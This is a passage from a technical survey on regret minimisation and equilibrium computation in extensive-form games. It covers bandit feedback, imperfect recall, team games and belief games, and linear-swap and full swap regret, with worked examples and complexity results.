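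The table leaves out constants and logarithms of *n* and *T*. The first two rows assume that the total payoff of a play has a fixed range, and the others allow a reward between 0 and 1 at each of the *H* stages. The first bound is in the form that Bai and colleagues calculated.

| Learner | Player 1 sees | Regret | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farina and colleagues | Total payoff | $N^2A^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | In expectation, for a fixed plan |
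| Maiti and colleagues | Total payoff | $\sqrt{ZT\log\lvert\mathcal V\rvert}$ | High probability |
| Kozuno and colleagues | Own path and rewards | $HN\sqrt{AT}$ | High probability |
| Balanced OMD | Own path and rewards | $\sqrt{H^3NAT}$ | High probability |
| Balanced FTRL | Own path and rewards | $\sqrt{HnT}$ | High probability |
| Adaptive FTRL | Own path and rewards | $H\sqrt{nT}$ | High probability |

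### Safe exploitation under bandit feedback

The earlier method for exploiting opponents at little risk mixed a safe plan with a learner's plan. Müller and colleagues adapt it to bandit feedback with importance-weighted estimates. If the safe plan gives every sequence a weight of at least κ, expected regret is at most 1 relative to the safe plan and, up to logarithmic factors, of order $\kappa^{-1}\sqrt{NH^3T}$ relative to any other fixed plan. The mixture keeps some weight on the safe plan until the last phase, which stops the estimates from getting too large.

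The condition on κ is restrictive. In the running example, the worked plan and the plan that always plays L both secure 5. The worked plan qualifies with κ = 0.2, and player 1 learns what every move earns by using it. A player who always plays L learns nothing about R, and one limited to a constant loss cannot try R often enough to learn its value. Müller and colleagues prove that, for small κ and long play, a player with constant regret relative to the safe plan must have regret of order at least $\sqrt{T/\kappa}$ relative to the best plan. Both of their upper bounds hold only in expectation.

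An experiment tested the combined method over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn's poker, restricting it to moves that the minimax plan uses. Against an opponent who always bet with a Jack, the minimax plan won nothing, and ordinary mirror descent lost money before it began to win. The combined method avoided the early losses and then won at a similar rate to mirror descent.

### Convergence of the current plans

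When both players use learners with high-probability regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$, their average plans approach equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, but their current plans need not converge. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose current plans do converge. With high probability, their error after *t* rounds is of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The method puts a logarithmic penalty on small weights. It also works on the sequence-form polytope, but each update there takes time at least proportional to the size of both players' decision trees.

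For matrix games, no method can guarantee a faster rate if the players do not know the game and cannot tell each other their moves. A faster rate is possible if each player sees the opponent's moves. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm for this setting whose current plans converge at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability.

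## Where the reduction fails or falls short

The reduction assumes that player 1 has perfect recall and measures regret against one fixed strategy. Without perfect recall, payoffs may no longer be linear on a polytope of manageable size. Stricter notions of regret compare the player's strategy with alternatives, most of which are not linear functions of the realisation plan.

### Forgetting an earlier move

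Suppose player 1 chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses U or V. The information set for the second choice has two parent sequences, L and R, so the consistency equation has no single right-hand side. Summing the two weights gives the valid equation $x_U+x_V=x_L+x_R=1$, but the payoff can depend on whether U followed L or R, which cannot be determined from $x_U$.

Giving each of the four longer sequences (LU, LV, RU and RV) its own weight keeps the payoff linear, but behaviour strategies must then satisfy $x_{LU}x_R=x_{RU}x_L$. The solutions do not form a convex set. The strategies (L, U) and (R, V) both satisfy the equation, but their average does not, because it has weight 1/2 on each of L, R, LU and RV, which makes the left side 1/4 and the right side 0.

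Player 1 can still achieve this average with a mixed strategy, by tossing a coin before the game to choose between (L, U) and (R, V). In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit Kuhn with showing that perfect recall is necessary for behaviour strategies to match mixed ones.

This kind of forgetting does no harm if player 1 may use mixed strategies. The four pure strategies, (L, U), (L, V), (R, U) and (R, V), are the same as the reduced pure plans of a player who remembers the first move, because anyone following a pure plan can work out the forgotten move from the plan. The learner can therefore work on the ordinary polytope for the game with memory, and player 1 draws a pure plan from $x^t$ before each round. Kaneko and Kline introduced the name A-loss recall for this kind of forgetting, which concerns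 only the player's own moves.

CFR can fail when run directly on the forgetful game. Suppose U yields 4 after L and 0 after R, while V yields 3 after either. CFR computes local payoffs as if player 1 had played to reach the information set, so it counts both nodes in full, giving 4 + 0 = 4 for U and 3 + 3 = 6 for V. The local learner therefore settles on V, after which L and R both yield 3. Both local regrets grow more slowly than *T*, but always playing L and U would yield 4, so total regret grows by about 1 per round. The proof for CFR multiplies each local regret by the comparator's weight on a single parent sequence. That step fails here because the local regret combines the nodes after L and R, while the comparator reaches only the node after L.

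### The absent-minded driver

A player may even forget having visited an information set. In a 1997 puzzle by Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver on a motorway with two identical-looking exits reaches one and cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1.

If the driver goes on with probability *p* at each exit, the expected payoff is

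$$0\,(1-p)+4\,p(1-p)+1\,p^2=4p-3p^2 .$$

The maximum is at *p* = 2/3, where the driver earns 4/3 on average. The only pure strategies are always leaving, which earns 0, and always going on, which earns 1. Randomising between them before setting out earns at most 1 on average, so here a behaviour strategy beats every mixed strategy.

The payoff is not linear in *p*, because a single drive can use the same probability twice. It is concave in this example, so an online method for concave payoffs could learn *p*. If the three payoffs were 1, 0 and 1, the expected payoff would be $1-p+p^2$, which equals 1 at $p=0$ and $p=1$ but 3/4 at $p=1/2$. This function is not concave, so it would not meet the method's assumption.

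Adding $p^2$ as a second coordinate makes the payoff linear again. With $x_1=p$ and $x_2=p^2$, the driver earns $4x_1-3x_2$. The possible pairs lie on a parabola, and a driver who first draws $p$ at random can reach every point between the parabola and the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This region is convex but has a curved edge, so no finite list of linear constraints describes it. With more information sets and repeated visits, the payoff becomes a polynomial in many probabilities. Carminati and colleagues cite work by Gimbert and colleagues that connects finding the best behaviour strategy to general polynomial optimisation.

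Most algorithms for forgetful players exclude the driver's problem. Carminati and colleagues require all nodes in an information set to be equally far from the root, so a player always knows how many moves have been made. The rest of this discussion makes the same assumption.

### Why forgetful games are hard

Koller and Megiddo proved that solving games without perfect recall is NP-hard, in the same 1992 paper that gave their algorithm for games with perfect recall. This holds even for games with one player and chance. Take a logical formula made of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. Chance picks a clause at random, and the player assigns truth values to its variables one at a time. The player sees only the current variable, not the clause, and does not remember earlier answers. The payoff is 1 if the answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.

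There is one information set for each variable, so a pure strategy is an assignment of truth values to all the variables, and its payoff is the share of clauses it satisfies. The best payoff is 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem. Randomising does not help, because a mixture's payoff is an average. (Dummy chance moves can ensure that each variable's question always comes at the same depth.)

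Finding a best reply takes one pass up the game tree under perfect recall, but is NP-hard in general without it, which also limits learning. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, no learner can take polynomial time per round and have regret of at most a polynomial in the size of the game times $\sqrt T$. If such a learner repeatedly played a game that encodes a satisfiability problem, its average payoff after polynomially many rounds would be close enough to the maximum to reveal whether a satisfying assignment exists.

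Carminati and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a player in a zero-sum game can secure a given expected payoff, up to a small error. Its difficulty depends on who forgets and which strategies are allowed. If only the player seeking the payoff forgets, the problem is NP-complete for both mixed and behaviour strategies. If both players forget, it is $\Delta_2^{\mathsf P}$-complete for mixed strategies and $\Sigma_2^{\mathsf P}$-complete for behaviour strategies. $\Delta_2^{\mathsf P}$ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time given immediate answers to NP questions. $\Sigma_2^{\mathsf P}$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" and is believed to be larger.

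Mixed and behaviour strategies can differ in computational difficulty even when forgetting is harmless in the sense above. If both players have A-loss recall, the method of Carminati and colleagues finds an equilibrium in mixed strategies in polynomial time, but finding the best behaviour strategy can still be $\Sigma_2^{\mathsf P}$-hard even if the player choosing it has A-loss recall.

### Teams as forgetful players

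A team whose members cannot talk during the game is equivalent to one forgetful player. In bridge, for example, this player forgets the first partner's cards when the move passes to the second. Conversely, giving each information set to a different member turns a forgetful player into a team. Mixed strategies correspond to teams that agree on a joint random plan beforehand, and behaviour strategies to teams whose members randomise independently.

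Carminati and colleagues illustrate the value of a joint plan with a signalling game. Chance draws a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to the first member of a team. That member publicly announces a bit, which need not be the true one. The second member and an opponent then each guess the true bit, and the team wins only if the second member's guess is right and the opponent's is wrong.

With a joint plan, the team can win half the time by tossing a coin in advance to decide whether the announcement will be true or false. The second member can then always work out the bit, while the opponent learns nothing from the announcement.

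Without a joint plan, the team wins at most a quarter of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the bit is 1 after a given announcement, and *r* the probability that the second member guesses 1. An opponent who knows the strategies can limit the team's chance of winning to the smaller of *qr*, by guessing 0, and (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), by guessing 1. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4.

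### Buying back linearity

One way to apply the methods for perfect recall to forgetful players is to restrict the class of games. Lanctot and colleagues defined well-formed games for this purpose. According to Carminati and colleagues, CFR produces the same plans in these games as it would if the player remembered everything. This allows a program to merge information sets and save memory. But well-formed games can be solved in polynomial time, so they cannot include the hard games above unless P = NP.

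The other way to handle a forgetful player is to build a larger game in which nobody forgets. In Carminati and colleagues' version, called the belief game, a coordinator replaces the forgetful player and uses only information that the player will never forget. The coordinator's belief is the set of nodes where play might be. At each belief, the coordinator issues a prescription, which specifies one move for every information set the player might be in.

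Suppose two poker players collude. Their coordinator sees the bets but not the cards, and tells the next player what to do with each possible card. The player follows the instruction for the card they hold. The coordinator then sees the bet and rules out every card whose instruction was to do something else. If the team members draw one of the coordinator's pure plans together before the game, each can then simulate the coordinator separately.

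In the signalling game, the coordinator first chooses among four prescriptions, because there are two announcements for each value of the bit. The winning joint plan puts weight 1/2 on "announce the bit" and 1/2 on "announce the opposite", each followed by the matching guess. This is an ordinary realisation plan and the expected payoff is linear in it, so any learner from the earlier sections can play the belief game.

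The drawback of the belief game is its size. In the worst case it has at least $b^{2k(d-4)}$ nodes, where *b* is the largest number of moves at a node, *d* is the depth of the tree, and *k* is the information complexity, which measures how much a player can forget or how much the knowledge of team members can differ.

Merging identical beliefs saves much of this space. Once the coordinator holds a given belief, the rest of the game does not depend on how the belief arose, so one decision point can serve all the routes to it. The coordinator's tree then becomes a network in which a decision point *I* can have several parents, and the consistency equation gets the sum that failed at the start of this section:

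$$\sum_{m\text{ at }I}x_m=\sum_{p\in\mathrm{parents}(I)}x_p .$$

The sum works here because the payoffs after *I* are the same on every route to it. In the forgetful version of the running example, those payoffs depended on whether player 1 had chosen L or R.

CFR on the network produces the same plans as CFR on the full belief game, and each round takes time proportional to the number of edges. If the original game has *H* nodes, each player's network has at most $H(b+1)^{k+1}$ edges. With multiplicative weights as the local learner, the average plans after *T* rounds are within $O(H\sqrt{k\log b/T})$ of equilibrium. Stearns's *Strategies for Extensive Form Games* describes another way to extend linear descriptions to forgetful players, which also needs few variables when recall is close to perfect.

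Carminati and colleagues compared predictive CFR⁺ on the network with column generation, which repeatedly adds best replies to a list of pure team strategies. In the three games below, players 1 and 2 form a team against player 3. The times include both setup and solving to an error of $10^{-4}$.

| Three-player game | Nodes | *k* | Edges in the team's network | CFR on the network | Column generation |
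|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 15.6 million | 98 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Liar's Dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 13.7 million | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Leduc hold'em, 6 cards, up to 5 bets a round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4.2 million | 43 seconds | over 6 hours |

The smallest game has the largest network, because its team members know the least about each other's cards. The network for Kuhn's poker with twelve cards no longer fit in memory, while column generation took under two seconds. The network is therefore most useful in large games where team members share most of their information.

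Some exponential growth seems unavoidable. Carminati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve even one-player forgetful games in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in *H*, for any function *f*, unless a similar algorithm exists for finding *k* mutually connected points in a graph. They also derive a lower bound on the dependence on *k* from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a basic logic problem takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had generated a disproof of that hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). If the hypothesis is false, this bound loses its support, but the NP-hardness result and the graph-based bound do not depend on it.

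### Alternatives that depend on the plan played

From here on, every player again has perfect recall. Regret so far has compared the learner with one plan used in every round. A stricter test asks whether the learner would have gained by a rule such as "whenever I drew this plan, I should have used that one instead". If $\lambda^t(\pi)$ is the probability of drawing pure plan π in round *t*, swap regret is

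$$\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal V}\lambda^t(\pi)\,\big\langle g^t,\phi(\pi)-\pi\big\rangle ,$$

where φ ranges over all functions from pure plans to pure plans. Constant functions give ordinary regret, so swap regret is never smaller.

Two-player zero-sum games do not require low swap regret, because low ordinary regret already leads to a Nash equilibrium. In other games, low ordinary regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow a mediator before hearing their recommended plans. Low swap regret leads to correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating even after hearing the recommendation. In simultaneous-move games, it also ensures that an opponent who understands the learner's algorithm can earn no more in the long run than by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond.

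In these four rounds of the running example, swap regret exceeds ordinary regret. In the last column, C and D are swapped in every plan that contains L, and other plans are unchanged.

| Round | Plan drawn | Player 2 | Earned | Always C | Swap C and D with L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, C | b | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | L, D | c, t | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | R, U, C | c, t | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | R, U, D | b | 20 | 10 | 20 |
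| **Total** | | | **95** | **120** | **140** |

The best fixed plan plays C and earns 120, so ordinary regret is 25. The swap earns the highest possible payoff in every round, so swap regret is 45. The swap uses the correlation between L and C, which realisation plans leave out.

On a probability simplex, every swap is linear. If $\phi$ sends option $i$ to the distribution $\phi(i)$, it sends the mixture $x$ to $\sum_i x_i\phi(i)$, which is a matrix times $x$. The corners of the simplex are linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any distributions we choose.

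The corners of a sequence-form polytope can be linearly dependent. In the running example, adding the plans (L, C) and (R, U, D) gives the same vector as adding (L, D) and (R, U, C). A linear map must preserve this equality. But the swap in the table turns the first pair into two plans that both contain D and the second into two plans that both contain C, so the swap is not linear.

Most swaps fail in this way. There are 6⁶ = 46,656 functions from Player 1's six pure plans to those same plans. In a linear function, the new choice between C and D can depend on the old choice among L, RU and RV or on the old choice between C and D, but not on both. This leaves 10 possible rules for that choice. The same argument leaves 33 rules for the new choice among L, RU and RV, so only 10 × 33 = 330 of the 46,656 functions are linear.

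### Linear-swap regret

Linear-swap regret allows only the alternatives that a matrix *M* can express, with $Mx$ a realisation plan for every realisation plan *x*:

$$\max_{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,\,Mx^t-x^t\rangle .$$

The output of such a map can still depend on the plan. In the four rounds from the first section, player 1 earned 40 and the best fixed plan would have earned 80. One such map replaces L by R and V, replaces V by U, and always plays D, so it sets $x'_{RV}=x_L$, $x'_{RU}=x_{RU}+x_{RV}$ and $x'_D=x_C+x_D$. Applied to the plans player 1 used, it would have earned 15 + 20 + 20 + 30 = 85, so linear-swap regret is 45 while ordinary regret is 40. In the more recent table, no linear map beats always playing C.

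Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, showed how to keep this regret low with polynomial-time updates. They build on an idea of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, which uses online linear optimisation a second time. In each round, a learner chooses a matrix $M^t$, and the player uses a plan that the matrix leaves unchanged, $x^t=M^tx^t$. Then

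$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,\,Mx^t-x^t\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,\,Mx^t\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,\,M^tx^t\rangle .$$

Once $x^t$ is fixed, $\langle g^t,Mx^t\rangle$ is linear in $M$, so the right-hand side is the ordinary regret of a linear learner that chooses matrices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some plan $x$ always satisfies $Mx=x$, and a linear program can find one by combining this equation with the constraints $Ex=e$ and $x\ge 0$.

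We still need to describe the allowed matrices without checking every pure plan. Farina and Pipis prove that polynomially many linear constraints are enough. The best-reply program from the earlier section suggests why. Each row of *M* must give a non-negative value on every plan. By linear-programming duality, this holds exactly when we can make all the row's entries non-negative by adding multiples of the consistency equations. Adding them does not change the row's values on realisation plans. We can therefore represent every allowed map by a matrix with no negative entries, and requiring $Mx$ to be consistent adds only linear equations.

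Projected gradient ascent on this set of matrices keeps linear-swap regret to at most $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the size of the game. The bound holds against any opponents, but the player must see the whole payoff vector after each round. If all players use the method, their average joint play approaches what Farina and Pipis call a linear-deviation correlated equilibrium.

Every correlated equilibrium is a linear-deviation correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false. The new condition is in turn stricter than extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the corresponding information set. Efficient learning algorithms for extensive-form correlated equilibrium already existed. They control regret for "trigger" deviations, in which a player who receives a particular recommendation ignores it and follows a fixed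 plan from then on.

Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, give an example, based on a game by von Stengel and Forges, in which a linear deviation is profitable but no trigger deviation is. A student privately learns whether they are a good or a bad type, and sends one of two signals to a professor. A mediator independently picks a random signal for each type, and the professor accepts exactly the signal picked for the good type. A bad student who knows only their own recommendation is accepted half the time, whichever signal they send. But a linear map can copy the good type's weights to the bad type's information set, and the professor then always accepts. This raises the student's expected payoff from 3.5 to 5 per round.

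### Faster rates when everyone learns

In November 2026 Pollatos and Marchesi improved the rate for self-play, where all players use the same method. If there are *n* players and each has at most *M* final sequences, after which they have no more decisions, every player's linear-swap regret is of order

$$n^2M^4\log T .$$

The method runs optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader over matrices, with a logarithmic penalty that keeps every entry positive. Optimism works only if the plans change slowly, but a small change in a matrix can greatly change its fixed point, the plan it leaves unchanged. For example, suppose a matrix moves 0.1% of the weight on C to D each time it is applied and nothing back. Its only fixed point puts all the weight on D. A second matrix that instead moves 0.1% of the weight on D to C differs from the first by at most 0.001 in any entry, but its only fixed point puts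 all the weight on C.

The logarithmic penalty helps because it measures relative changes, so a fall from 0.001 towards 0 counts as large. Pollatos and Marchesi prove that, in games with perfect recall, the squared movement of the unchanged plan is at most $200M^4$ times the movement of the matrix under this measure. The proof uses the treeplex norm of Fan and colleagues and works up the tree one information set at a time.

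On polytopes without a tree structure, the algorithm mixes the matrix's output with a fixed reference plan, which gets a small weight $\lambda$. This stabilises the plan that the mixed map leaves unchanged, but adds regret of order $\lambda T$. Choosing $\lambda$ of order $T^{-2/3}$ gives total regret of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in the size of the game.

The logarithmic bound becomes useful only after very long play. With the constants from the proofs and losses between −1 and 1, it is about 700,000 ln *T* for the running example, where player 1 has five final sequences and player 2 has six. Regret can never exceed 2*T*, which is smaller than the bound for the first five million rounds.

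### The limits of full swap regret

A learner could also treat each of the *N* pure plans as a vertex of a simplex and aim for low swap regret there. Blum and Mansour's method achieves average swap regret ε after about $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds, but *N* is usually exponential in the size of the game. In 2024, Dagan and colleagues, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found methods that need only about $(\log N)^{1/\epsilon}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a player whose decision tree has *d* end points, this is at most about $d^{1/\epsilon}$, which is polynomial in *d* for any fixed ε, but the degree grows as ε shrinks.

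A much better rate is impossible in general. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, first released in May 2026, prove that there are arbitrarily large decision trees for which no learner can guarantee expected average swap regret below ε within

$$T\le\exp\!\big(c\,\min(d^{1/14},\,\epsilon^{-1/6})\big)$$

rounds, for some constant *c* > 0. The result, which had appeared earlier in a short preprint, assumes perfect recall and linear payoffs. It applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, and even if the adversary fixes all payoff vectors in advance.

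In the hard game, player 1 first chooses among several copies of the earlier game, in which player 2 opens with one of many moves and player 1 has two replies to each. A copy with *n* openings has 2^*n* pure plans, and we can write each as a list of *n* signs, divided by $\sqrt n$. Two random lists are nearly perpendicular. For *n* = 1,000, their inner product is typically about 0.03, while each list's product with itself is 1. A payoff vector equal to one of these lists therefore gives that plan a payoff of 1 and the other randomly chosen plans almost nothing. The adversary can thus imitate a simplex with exponentially many unrelated options, for which hard payoff sequences already existed.

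Because the powers in the formula are small, the theorem's lower bound is large only for very large games. Even if *d* is 10¹⁴, $d^{1/14}$ is only 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000 rounds. But the theorem rules out any method that reaches average swap regret ε in a number of rounds polynomial in both *d* and 1/ε. Such methods exist for ordinary and linear-swap regret.

The table summarises the guarantees for games with perfect recall and full payoff vectors. It leaves out constants and, in the third row, logarithmic factors.

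| Alternatives | Opponents | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | Arbitrary | Total regret $\sqrt{T\ln\lvert\mathcal V\rvert}$ |
| Linear maps, Farina and Pipis | Arbitrary | Total regret polynomial in game size, times $\sqrt T$ |
| All maps | Arbitrary | Average regret ε after $d^{1/\epsilon}$ rounds |
| Linear maps, Pollatos and Marchesi | All players use the method | Total regret $n^2M^4\log T$ |

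Some nonlinear alternatives can still be handled efficiently. On pure plans, the swap in the four-round table is a polynomial of degree two, since the new weight of D is $x_Lx_C+(1-x_L)x_D$. Anagnostides and colleagues cite an efficient learner for all polynomial maps of any fixed degree.

For such a map φ, a distribution over plans can replace a fixed point if applying φ to every plan leaves the distribution's average unchanged. Starting from any plan $x_1$, applying φ repeatedly gives $x_2,\dots,x_{K+1}$. Choosing uniformly at random among the first *K* plans approximately meets this condition, because applying φ changes the average by only $(x_{K+1}-x_1)/K$.

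The lower bound concerns learning, and some other algorithm might compute a correlated equilibrium directly. Whether any algorithm can do so efficiently in sequential games is still an open problem. The closest negative result is in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, October 2026), which studies games where each player chooses a point from a polytope and payoffs are linear in each player's own choice. The paper proves that computing a correlated equilibrium in these games is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium if the error must be exponentially small and the answer may list only polynomially many joint strategies. Allowing a larger error, of one over a polynomial, leaves the problem equally hard if a conjecture about approximate Nash equilibria holds. OpenAI recently announced a proof of that conjecture, but the paper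 still treats it as an assumption. The polytopes in these proofs are not sequence-form polytopes, so an efficient algorithm that exploits the tree structure remains possible.
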